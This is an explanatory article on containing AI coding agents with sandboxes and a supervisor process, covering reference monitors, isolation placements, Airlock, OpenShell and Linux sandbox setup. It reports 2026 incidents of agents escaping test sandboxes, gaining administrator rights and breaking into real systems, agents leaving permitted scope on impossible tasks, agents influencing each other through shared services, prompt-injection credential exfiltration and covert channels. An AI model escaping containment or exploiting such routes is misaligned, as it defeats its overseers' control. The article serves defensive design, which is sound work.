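# Containing an AI agent with a supervisor process: the perimeter, control requests, pause and resume

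## What an agent, a sandbox and a supervisor are

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it run commands, edit files and call online services, step by step, until it completes a task. An agent that runs commands can do nearly anything its user account permits, so developers often run it inside a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or the hardware limits what a program can read, write, run or contact. A separate process, the supervisor, runs outside the sandbox. It stores the rules, starts and stops the agent, and decides what happens when the agent needs something the rules do not already allow.

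That last duty causes most of the difficulty. An agent fails at ordinary jobs if its sandbox never opens, including any that need a new library from the internet, but a sandbox that opens whenever the agent asks limits nothing. So the supervisor has to relax particular limits for particular reasons and then restore them, while the agent keeps running and nobody can predict what it will do next.

In 2026, containment failed at companies that had strong reasons to get it right. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how models under test in July got past the controls around them and broke into real systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers unauthorised access to real systems by its Claude models during evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs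 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has made a similar admission. In late September, OpenAI paused training runs after a further incident, as the cryptographer Matthew Green recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some safeguards for their tests, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an everyday coding agent would break into real systems.

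### The agent's loop

In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing automated test in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history). The agent works for 40 minutes and issues 120 commands, an average of one every 20 seconds. During that time, it sends its supervisor 6 requests for things outside its limits. One is to download a package (a ready-made library of code) from a registry (the public server that distributes packages).

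The mechanism behind this is simple. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool here is any program that the model can call with arguments, such as one that writes a file or runs a shell command. The program around the model, the harness, does the actual running. Their algorithm, applied to the failing test, goes like this:

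1. The harness assembles a list of messages: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the programmer's request.
2. It sends the list to the model, which returns text. The text contains a tool call, say, to run the test suite.
3. The harness parses the call, runs the command and captures the output, perhaps an error that names a missing library.
4. It adds the call and the output to the list and sends the longer list back to the model.

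Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of passes. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into operations on a real machine.

Nobody can review an agent's 120 commands before the run, as they could with a build script, because the model generates the commands during the run. If M is the list of messages, the model's next output is x = LLM(M), and each pass adds x and the result of running x to M. Command 80 therefore depends on the output of the previous 79, including the contents of any files they printed, and usually on some randomness in how the model picks its words. Pirch and colleagues see the same variability in "skills", written descriptions of how to do a job that users install in an agent, because one skill can lead to different tool calls when the model, the task or the surrounding text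 changes.

Much of the text in M comes from strangers. A comment in a source file or a package's description goes into the same list as the programmer's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will later read. It cites work in which attackers who adapted their text to the defence they faced reached a 50% success rate against eight defences designed for this problem. The survey also covers accidental cases, where a badly worded request overrides the standing instructions or a long history gradually changes the agent's behaviour.

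So an instruction to stay within bounds can guide the agent but can't enforce the limit. As Pirch and colleagues point out, security rules in an agent's instruction files take effect only if the model follows them, and later text can override them. Such instructions are still useful, and Anthropic now wants outside testers to state the boundaries in every prompt as one layer of protection among several. But when the instructions fail, something other than the agent's own model has to block the operation.

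### The perimeter and its three states

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, whatever the agent's reasons. Willison (2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*: if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can extract them from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or an inventive model. Anthropic's post divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one failure could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with every new power developers give the agent. A sandbox is one way to cap that damage.

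The perimeter is the full set of limits in force on the agent and on every process it starts. In the example, the agent may read and write inside the repository and use the tools already on the machine, but it cannot reach the registry or the open internet. Covering every process matters because the agent can run the test suite with one command, and the suite may then start dozens of further processes that never appear to the harness as tool calls.

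The supervisor keeps the policy, the written rules that determine whether an operation is allowed, refused or held for a person to decide. The operator, a person or an organisation, writes the policy and decides on the held operations. The supervisor sets the limits and handles the exceptions. The operating system can apply those limits to each operation as it happens, so the supervisor doesn't need to read all 120 commands.

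The agent asks the supervisor for exceptions by sending control requests, which are messages asking for access, a pause or a change of policy. The requests and the supervisor's answers travel over a connection called the control channel. A control request has no effect until the supervisor acts on it, and the supervisor should treat it as a claim that may be false. For example, the agent may write that the test cannot pass without a certain package. That may be true, or a planted comment may have led the model to write it. If the supervisor agrees to the request, it issues a grant, which permits a stated operation on a stated object, such as a specific version of the package from a specific registry. A lease is a grant that ends at a set time unless someone renews it.

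An agent that meets a limit should be able to ask the supervisor and get a clear answer, even if the answer is no, rather than simply fail. Anthropic warns its testers that agents facing an impossible task will often look for other ways to complete it, and may leave their permitted scope in doing so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its analysis of the July events. Being able to ask gives the agent such an exit. It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that this would reduce the bad behaviour.

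The perimeter is up when every limit is in force, opened when a grant relaxes only one named limit, and down when any process runs with no limits. The agent in the example starts with the perimeter up. The supervisor opens it towards the registry by granting the download, then restores the limit afterwards. If the programmer instead runs the agent's install command outside the sandbox, the perimeter is down, even if that process lasts a few seconds and the agent's other commands stay inside. A reviewer can work out the added risk of an opened perimeter by looking at the one relaxed limit, but when the perimeter is down, the worst case is anything the programmer's account can do.

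Supervisors also crash, and connections drop. A safeguard fails closed if it refuses operations when it breaks, and fails open if it allows them. If a supervisor fails open, any crash lets the agent perform operations that nobody approved.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone can run another person's program on private data and be sure that the program does not pass the data on. He called the task of preventing such leaks the "confinement problem". He wrote that a program can do harm by doing its job badly, which at least leaves evidence in the form of wrong output, or by leaking data, which generally leaves no sign. If an agent botches the repair, the test still fails, but the test may pass even if the agent has sent a password somewhere.

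His starting rule was total isolation, meaning that a confined program makes no calls to any other program. The program must also keep no memory from one use to the next. He called this sufficient but impractical. Even innocent-looking calls to the operating system can carry information out. Some leaks go through storage, such as a file that the program's owner can read later. Others go through legitimate channels; his example is the bill for the service, which the owner has to see. The rest go through what he called covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the load that the program places on the machine.

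Lampson therefore settled for a weaker rule, transitivity. If a confined program calls another program that is not trusted, that program must be confined too. For the coding agent, this rule covers the test runner, every script in the repository and the new package once it is downloaded. Some program has to run unconfined, and for Lampson that was the supervisor, by which he meant the part of the operating system that runs other programs. The user has to trust the supervisor not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

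A modern supervisor is in the same position, and control requests make it harder because a request is itself a legitimate channel, like the bill. The agent picks the package name, so if the supervisor forwards that name to a server on the internet, the agent has sent a few words to the outside world. Lampson's remedy, which he called masking, was to let the caller determine what goes into the channel. A supervisor can approximate this by building the outgoing request itself from a list of known packages, so that the agent only picks an entry. Where a complete block is impractical, Lampson accepted a limit on how much information gets through. Six requests over 40 minutes can carry little information if they are short and in a fixed format, but that limit disappears if they can contain free text of any length.

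Lampson acknowledged that his approach does not guarantee that a program that works when free will still work when confined. An agent's control requests are mostly attempts to deal with that breakage. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. A builder can reduce leakage and bound the known part of it, but should not claim to have found every channel.

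### Three conditions on the thing that checks

The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different security clearances could share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's views. The panel assumed a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run any program. An agent with a shell is in nearly the same position, whatever its motives. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to the untrusted user, its tools to system calls, and the program around the model to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

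The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can be a matrix, with a row for each thing that acts, a column for each thing it might act on, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the agent's row, the cell for the repository contains "read, write" and the cell for the registry is empty. The supervisor fills in the registry cell when access is granted and empties it when the grant ends. The operating system enforces the matrix.

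Anderson set three conditions on any such mechanism. The system must always invoke it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

"Always" includes child processes and the minutes when the perimeter is open. The harness therefore can't be the only checkpoint, because it can check the command that starts the tests but not what the tests then do. According to Anderson, any programs exempted from the checks become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two conditions themselves. That apparatus is now called the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for the perimeter to hold. When the impatient programmer ran the install command outside the sandbox, the installer became part of the trusted computing base, though no one had examined it.

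To satisfy the condition on tampering, a builder has to keep the supervisor's code, its policy and its record of current grants where the agent cannot write. If the agent can write to the repository, the policy file should be kept elsewhere. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents in the style of OpenClaw, an extensible personal assistant, and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed input. An attacker who subverts the input processing can therefore reach the access checks too. The study left out coding agents because they tend to have tighter boundaries, so the finding does not carry over to them directly, but it does show how easily designers can leave the checks within an attacker's reach. Some projects in the survey avoid this by running an existing agent, unchanged, inside a runtime that enforces the limits from outside. Anderson's scheme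 also assumes that the system can identify its users and protect its communications with them. A supervisor therefore has to be able to distinguish the operator's approval from the agent's claim to have it.

Present-day systems do worst on the size condition. Anderson set it because, if nobody can establish that the mechanism works in all cases, there is no basis for calling the system secure. His example was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while acting on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

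A disciplined builder can make a supervisor much smaller than that, with a handful of message types, a policy that a person can read in one sitting, and no features unrelated to the limits. The condition is also a reason not to make a language model the sole judge of requests, since nobody can test all of its answers. But even a small supervisor usually runs on a large kernel. When the kernel enforces the limits, it is also part of the trusted computing base, and a modern kernel is many times the size of the system that Anderson rejected. Different kinds of isolation expose more or less of that code to the agent, and each has different drawbacks. Buyers often cannot tell how much is exposed. Willison complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

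## Choosing where the supervisor runs

An agent that can modify its supervisor can change the rules it runs under, so a builder has to decide where the supervisor runs before writing any rules. The builder first lists everything that might compromise the perimeter, then puts the supervisor where nothing on that list can write to its memory, files or kernel.

### What goes on the list

For the coding agent with the failing test, the model is the first component to distrust, since strangers write part of its input. Next are the code it generates, the test suite, the repository's scripts and every package the agent downloads. The harness is harder to judge. The programmer chose it and a reputable company may have written it, but it spends the whole session parsing text from the model and from tools, and a bug in that parsing could give control to whoever wrote the text. The kernel underneath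 the sandboxed programs is harder still to judge. Those programs constantly request that it open files and connections, and a flaw in how it handles a request could let a program escape the sandbox.

Published designs differ widely in which components they trust. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents' commands. It trusts the machine's kernel, the supervisor and the program that runs the agent, and leaves kernel flaws out of scope. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent has already taken over the kernel of its own virtual machine, and also distrusts the host machine's operating system.

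Some programs outside the sandbox belong on the list too. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary on the July incident at OpenAI, argues that the boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, which explains how the company's coding agent confines commands, gives an everyday example in which the agent may change code in the project folder and the programmer's editor may later run that code outside any sandbox. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts.

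### Five placements

A container isolates a group of processes by giving them their own view of files, network and other processes, but they still share the host's kernel. A virtual machine (VM) instead runs a separate guest kernel on virtual hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor.

| Where the supervisor runs | What has to work correctly | What the agent gains if it breaks out |
|---|---|---|
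| In the harness's own process | The whole harness, including its parsing code | The rules, any credentials in memory and everything the user's account can do |
| In a separate process on the same kernel | The supervisor and the host's kernel | Through a kernel flaw, the whole machine, supervisor included |
| Outside a container that holds the agent | The supervisor, the host's kernel and the container software | The same |
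| On the host, outside a VM that holds the agent | The supervisor, the hypervisor and the host's operating system | Through a guest kernel flaw, only the VM; through a hypervisor flaw as well, the machine |
| In a second VM that the hardware isolates | The processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's VM | Through flaws in the guest kernel and the host, still not the supervisor's policy or stored credentials |

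A shared process has the weakness that Pirch and colleagues found in their four assistants, but it can still be useful for enforcing fixed limits. With Sandlock, a harness can have the kernel remove its own file and network rights after start-up, and the kernel then enforces the restriction. Sandlock needs a separate parent process to decide cases during the run, so a harness that confines itself cannot request exceptions.

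On a programmer's own machine, the supervisor usually runs as a separate process on the same kernel. OpenAI's reasons for this choice are that developers reconfigure their laptops on a whim, copying such a setup into a container takes work, and some tools only run on the host. Codex therefore confines commands on the host, using the operating system's own facilities. Its standard setting for a project allows writes inside the project folder and blocks the network, but it permits reads almost anywhere the user can read, because compilers depend on files all over the disk. OpenAI acknowledges that files containing secret keys may remain readable, though a command cannot upload them directly while the network is off. That protection weakens once a supervisor opens the network for a package download, so a builder who plans to grant network access should restrict reads as well.

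Having this layer make more decisions also adds code to the trusted computing base. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox from AWS that sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. An operator can write a rule that blocks outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer's data using any tool. Marc Brooker of AWS concedes that the checkpoints include complex interpreters and protocol handlers, and that a bug in them could let the agent bypass the policy.

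An ordinary container changes what the agent can see, but the agent still makes its system calls to the host's kernel. gVisor, a container system from Google, puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the agent and the host's kernel. According to Wang and Zheng, this improves isolation but slows some build tools and breaks others. NVIDIA recommends going further by using virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. Even then, a builder has to check whether the sandbox's kernel or the host enforces each limit, because an agent that takes over the sandbox's kernel can remove any limit enforced there.

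### What the walls cost in start-up time

Wang and Zheng list approximate start-up times for five mechanisms. Sandlock takes 6 milliseconds and bubblewrap, a small Linux tool that wraps a single command, takes 30. Firecracker, a stripped-down VM, takes 100, gVisor takes 200, and Docker, the common container system, takes 300 when it runs without administrator rights.

If the agent in the example started a fresh sandbox for each of its 120 commands, it would wait 0.7 seconds in total with Sandlock, 3.6 with bubblewrap, 12 with Firecracker, 24 with gVisor and 36 with Docker. Even 36 seconds is only 1.5% of a 40-minute session. Wang and Zheng have busier agents in mind, which run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, Docker's start-up would take 9 seconds of each minute, which a waiting programmer would notice.

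These figures come from one team, and Wang works for the company whose name is on Sandlock's code. The paper's own benchmarks time only Sandlock and Docker. A container or VM can stay up between commands, so the agent waits for start-up only once, although one command can then leave files or running processes behind for the next. For most builders, start-up time is a poor reason to choose weaker isolation.

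### How Anthropic contains Claude in three products

Anthropic's May 2026 account describes three products that contain the agent in different ways. On claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. Claude has no access to the user's machine, which keeps the possible damage small but also limits what it can do for the user.

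Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the programmer's computer. At launch, it could read freely but needed approval for every write, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that allows writes in the project folder and denies network access by default, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

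Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic did not think they should have to judge shell commands. Cowork runs the agent's code in a full VM that can access only the folder the user picked and Claude's own settings folder. Credentials stay in the host's password store. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained full control inside the VM. The isolation also keeps corporate security teams' monitoring software out of the VM. This annoyed the teams, who have to rely on logs exported afterwards.

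In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise that tested the case for a hard boundary around an agent. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have helped.

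Those limits can also fail, and Anthropic reports that the failures came from parts it had written itself. The hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's filters held up, but a custom proxy, which relays network traffic, checked only whether a destination was on the approved list. An outside researcher showed that data could leave Cowork through an approved address. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permission for everything the agent can do there, and the proxy for Anthropic's own service passes only requests that carry the VM's own session token.

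### The harness, inside or outside

Anthropic first ran Cowork's whole agent loop inside the VM, which made Cowork unusable whenever the VM failed to start. It then moved the loop out and left only code execution inside, so Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault when the VM fails. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still restricts the code the agent runs. Willison promotes a similar arrangement, which he calls an external sandbox. The harness stays on the programmer's machine and sends each piece of code to a sandbox server. In November 2026 he released three such servers, which work with several existing coding agents.

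The drawback is that a harness outside the sandbox still reads untrusted material with the user's full rights. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on untrusted input before the user had consented to anything. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for consent before reading a project's settings. An outside harness may also start helper programs, which the sandbox around the agent's commands does not cover.

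A harness inside the sandbox is subject to the same limits as everything else there, but it needs a permanent connection to the model provider's servers. Cowork's proxy failure shows that checking only the destination of that traffic is not enough. On balance, running the harness inside is the safer default for an agent that reads text written by strangers. If the harness runs outside for reliability, it should have its own restricted account and run in a separate process from the supervisor.

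The powers of the outer process matter as much as where the harness runs. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted prompt, or a tired user clicking "approve", can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork's first design had no component that could grant exceptions, which prevented that mistake but also ruled out legitimate requests. A supervisor can avoid both problems if it can lift one named limit but has no function for running the agent's commands outside the sandbox.

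### OpenShell's four components

OpenShell, a runtime from NVIDIA for confining agents, keeps the harness inside and divides the supervising work among several programs. Abdollahi and colleagues describe four components:

- The gateway is the only one that the user deals with. Through it the user creates agents, supplies policies and credentials, and exchanges messages with agents while they work. It launches one supervisor for each agent.
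- The supervisor checks outgoing traffic against the policy, adds credentials, opens the real network connections and relays the data.
- The broker is a small process inside the sandbox, without special rights, that starts the agent as its child. It intercepts every attempt by the agent to use the network and forwards it to the supervisor. It also applies the limits on which files the agent may touch.
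- The compute driver sets up the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

When the coding agent's installer tries to reach the package registry, the broker intercepts the attempt and passes it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks whether the policy allows the registry and, if it does, makes the connection itself, so the agent never connects to the internet directly. Even if an attacker took over the broker, the compute driver would still block every way out except through the supervisor.

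The file limits are weaker because the broker applies them from inside the sandbox, and only to the agent it starts. They do not cover the broker itself or anything else running beside it. In a two-container setup, the sandbox and the supervisor also share a kernel. *Airlock* tries to fix both weaknesses.

### Airlock, step by step

Abdollahi and colleagues, who work at Imperial College London and Microsoft, put the agent and the supervisor in two confidential VMs. The processor shields the memory of a confidential VM even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. Their design uses Arm's version of this technology, with modified firmware, and works as follows:

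1. Each VM has a policy that identifies the other by a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it started with. The firmware checks that the two policies agree. It then gives the VMs a block of shared memory that nobody else can read, and cuts off any memory that the agent's VM shared with the host. Neither the agent's VM nor the host can change the installed policy.
2. The user creates an agent through OpenShell's gateway, which runs in the supervisor's VM, and supplies a list of permitted network destinations, a list of permitted file paths and the credentials.
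3. The compute driver, also on the supervisor's side, tells a small launcher in the agent's VM to create a container with the broker in it. The supervisor connects to the broker, which starts the agent. The supervisor's VM accepts no connections from the agent's side.
4. Network requests cross to the supervisor through a virtual socket device. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request, then connects through its own network card. The agent has only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved destinations.
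5. File requests cross through a virtual file device. The supervisor's VM stores the files and applies the file policy to every process in the agent's VM, including the broker.

If the agent takes over its own kernel, it can forge requests and impersonate the broker, but the supervisor already treats every message as untrusted, so forged requests go through the same checks. The agent still has no network card or disk of its own. If it did find another route to the network, it wouldn't have the user's credentials.

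This design shrinks the part of the system that the agent can access, but the trusted part is still not small by Anderson's standard. It includes the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's VM, including a full Linux kernel. The additions alone come to about 12,600 lines of code, 629 of them in the firmware, though some of those lines run on the agent's side, where nobody has to trust them.

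The extra boundary adds less overhead than one might expect. The median round trip for a signal between the two VMs took 9.9 microseconds by the new firmware route, down from 38.5 by the usual route through the host. Socket throughput for bulk data was 51 to 70% lower than between two processes inside a single VM. Most file operations lost at most 14% of their performance, but when a program forced every small write to disk immediately, the median wait rose to two and a half times the baseline.

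On 12 benchmark tasks, each run six times with the OpenClaw assistant, Airlock raised the average time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Local work took 33% longer, but waiting for the model took up more than 70% of the time in both setups, which hid most of that slowdown. The 7% is a rough figure because the number of steps the agent took varied between runs, and disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock.

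These results all come from substitute hardware. No commercial processor with the Arm feature was available, so the team used an emulator to check that the design worked and measured its speed on a cheap development board that imitates the protected VMs in software. The team calls the results a best-effort approximation. A version for Intel or AMD processors is future work and would need those companies' cooperation. The team argues for the system's security from its design, and that argument depends on hardware protection that the test board does not have.

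The paper also explicitly excludes physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent, and misuse of remote services that the policy permits. Lampson's covert channels also remain. An agent colluding with the host could still signal to it through timing or through the few device settings that the host still handles.

### Can any software wall hold a capable agent?

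Some security experts think this whole approach requires more than software can deliver. Much of their evidence comes from Green's essay of September 2026, though he says he is mostly weighing other people's arguments. He writes that agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems began looking for a route to the open internet around April, had one by late May, and had administrator rights on a research cluster by 19 July. In a later passage, quoted by Willison, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes influencing one another through a shared service. He thinks email or shared documents could play the same role among personal agents. Sandboxing each agent separately therefore does not isolate it if several agents can write to the same place.

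In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says the VM approach won't work. He quotes a tester who found that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber got past an off-the-shelf VM often enough to remove all doubt. The tester blames the amount of code such a VM exposes, including code for conveniences like a display.

One reply is that OpenAI's sandbox was weak. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, believes that an open model from 2025 with the right tools could have escaped it, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* makes a similar case, though its writer runs Coder, which sells development environments, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Green's own chronology partly supports this view. An OpenAI team noticed an agent's odd activity in late May, but nobody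 acted until early July, and the team then rebuilt the affected machine without patching a flaw that had been public for weeks.

The TechRadar column borrows a scale for comparing sandboxes, which runs from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, for limits built into the structure of the system. A limit that the confined program can ignore scores 1. One that the program cannot bypass but an operator can reconfigure scores 2, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. A supervisor that issues grants cannot relax an irreversible limit, but the two can be combined. In both OpenShell and Airlock, a fixed outer wall leaves the supervisor as the only exit, and the supervisor applies adjustable rules there.

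A second reply is to make the perimeter harder to escape. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), computer scientist James Mickens says his group published work the previous year on new software and hardware for this purpose. Airlock is part of the same effort, but it too relies on software behaving correctly at the boundary.

The objection does refute the common belief that a standard VM is enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Anthropic reported in May that its hypervisors had been dependable, but that was before the VM test Schneier quotes. The report also concerns products in ordinary use, so it doesn't show what a model built for attack can do. Still, OpenAI had about five weeks between the first warning and its first response, and a wall that slows an agent down is useful if someone is watching and ready to stop it. A programmer using an ordinary coding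 agent can reasonably run the supervisor as a separate process on a patched kernel. An agent that can find new software flaws should at least not share a kernel with its supervisor, and it should have no access to real credentials.

Stronger isolation doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a gym's agent whose permissions covered which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a service, and the policy has to control what it may do there. Even a perfectly isolated supervisor will relay a harmful request if its rules allow it.

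## Raising the perimeter before the agent starts

If an agent runs without restrictions for even a second, it may open a file, make a connection or start a helper process that later rules do not cover. The supervisor therefore has to set every limit before the agent starts. On a developer's own machine, it can do this with built-in operating system features, most of which need no administrator rights.

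### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

On macOS, the facility is Seatbelt, which checks a process's operations against a profile, a list of rules supplied when the process starts. A profile usually begins by denying everything and then adds exceptions, such as reading the system's libraries or writing in the project folder. Writing the exceptions takes most of the effort, because a compiler that cannot read files or start other programs is useless. AI Engineer's account of a 2025 conference talk describes a team that pieced together its profile from existing examples, mainly the Chromium browser's, because Seatbelt's documentation was hard to find. Willison (2025) called the command that applies a profile "grossly under-documented". It is therefore safer to test each rule on the actual system than to trust its name.

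Linux has no single equivalent, so sandboxes combine several mechanisms. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of something that processes normally share, such as the folder tree or the network. Bubblewrap uses namespaces to build such a view for one command. It can make the system folders read-only, make the project folder writable, and leave out everything else. If the command's network namespace has no link to the real network, the command can't connect to the internet directly.

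Landlock leaves files visible but has the kernel refuse access to them. A process uses it to give up some of its own rights, so it doesn't need an administrator's help. The first version covered only files. The fourth added rules for TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, and the sixth added limits on signaling or contacting other processes on the same machine. According to Wang and Zheng, Landlock does not cover UDP or ICMP, two other kinds of network traffic.

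Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. The filter can let a call through, refuse it, or hold it while a supervisor decides. It can read the numbers passed with the call but not the memory those numbers may point to. Seccomp can block all network connections, but its filter can't distinguish the package registry from an unknown server, because the destination address is in memory.

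Products change which of these they use. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex switched its Linux sandbox to bubblewrap in version 0.115, which ended support for Windows Subsystem for Linux 1 (WSL1). A reviewer should check which version is installed before relying on any description of the sandbox.

### A proxy as the only way out

Many tasks need some network access. Operators identify destinations by domain name, such as the registry's, while the kernel works with addresses and ports. A common design removes direct network access and leaves one connection to a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code does this on Linux with a Unix socket, which connects processes on the same machine. The proxy checks the domain a command requests and prompts the user about new ones. The programmer therefore sees a prompt when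 the coding agent's installer first requests the registry.

The proxy can enforce its list only if the operating system blocks every other route. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by OpenAI engineer Wiesen, describes a prototype that used environment variables, settings that programs read when they start, to point network traffic at a dead address. Ordinary tools mostly followed these settings, but Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" because a program could ignore them and open its own connection. The redesigned version runs offline commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks that account's outgoing traffic. Creating the account and the rule requires administrator rights at set-up, which the team had hoped to avoid.

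Codex also has an optional proxy, and its settings are easy to misread. The proxy has no effect when command networking is off, but if networking is on and the proxy is off, commands get unrestricted network access. An operator who wants to limit commands to a short list of sites has to turn on both and write the list.

Even a correctly installed proxy may inspect little of the traffic. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the hostname the program supplies and does not decrypt the connection. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the list, and suggests a custom proxy that decrypts traffic for operators who need a stronger guarantee. The sandbox must then trust that proxy's certificate. The custom proxy can read any passwords in the traffic, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

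Allowing hosts by name is also risky because the owner of a domain can change the address behind it after the check. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once at start-up and uses that address for the whole run. This rules out wildcard names, since the supervisor can't look up every possible match in advance. Codex checks the address before allowing a hostname, but OpenAI acknowledges that this reduces the risk without removing it.

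### The start-up sequence

A Linux supervisor can raise the perimeter in seven steps. It may start the whole agent or, as in Codex and Claude Code, a single command. The core of the steps' order comes from Wang and Zheng, and Linux imposes some of the rest.

1. **Load and check the policy.** The supervisor reads the rules, rejects any that it doesn't understand, looks up hostnames and confirms that the kernel supports every limit. If it waits until the agent is running, the agent may be able to alter the file first, and an error in the policy will come to light too late.
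2. **Fork.** The supervisor creates a child process, which begins as a copy of its parent. If the supervisor applied the limits before forking, it would confine itself as well, and could no longer open connections on the agent's behalf.
3. **Clean up what the child inherited.** The child closes files it doesn't need and removes credentials from its environment. Landlock doesn't withdraw access to a file that is already open, so closing it has to come before the agent's code runs.
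4. **Give up the ability to regain privileges.** The child sets a Linux flag called no_new_privs. From then on, programs such as sudo, which normally run with an administrator's rights, gain nothing extra when the child starts them. An ordinary user's process can't apply Landlock rules or a seccomp filter without this flag, so step 5 fails if the child skips it.
5. **Apply the file and network rules.** Landlock goes first and the seccomp filter second. In the opposite order, the filter might hold the calls that the child needs to set up Landlock, with no supervisor yet listening for them.
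6. **Attach the supervisor.** The supervisor takes over the connection on which the kernel reports held calls. If the design has a proxy, the proxy must be ready by now too.
7. **Release the child.** The child has been waiting for a signal. When it comes, the child replaces its own program with the agent's, and the limits stay in force.

The damage from releasing the child too early depends on the design. If the seccomp filter is already in place, calls that need the supervisor hang or fail, which is a nuisance but safe. If the supervisor adds limits from outside, for example by writing firewall rules for a container that is already running, the agent has unrestricted network access until the rules are in place. If any setup step fails, the child should exit without running the agent's program.

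In step 1, the supervisor should show the operator the merged policy with every path written out in full, because a policy can be wrong even if it has no typing mistakes. Claude Code merges lists of permitted paths from several settings files, so each file may look harmless while the combined list is too broad. The meaning of a relative path also depends on which file it is in. A single dot refers to the project folder in a project's settings, but to Claude Code's own configuration folder in the user's personal settings.

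Windows requires different tools for a similar sequence. In Wiesen's design, a set-up program creates the sandbox accounts and creates or checks the firewall rules. A small runner then starts under one of those accounts, gives up most of its rights to write files, and launches the command. The main Codex program couldn't do all of this itself because it couldn't reliably start a restricted process under another Windows account.

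### Why child processes inherit the limits

When a Linux process forks, the kernel copies its Landlock rules, its seccomp filter and its no_new_privs flag to the child. Starting a new program doesn't clear them. A process can add restrictions but has no system call for removing them. If the coding agent's test command starts 40 more processes, all 40 have at least the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the same inheritance for Git, package managers and test runners under Codex. This comes close to meeting Anderson's condition that the system always invoke the check.

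Inherited restrictions don't cover work that a sandboxed program hands to a process outside the sandbox. Docker's command-line program, for example, mostly passes requests to a background service that was running before the agent started and has its own, much wider rights. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the host. Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing them as exceptions that run outside it, where the perimeter doesn't restrict them.

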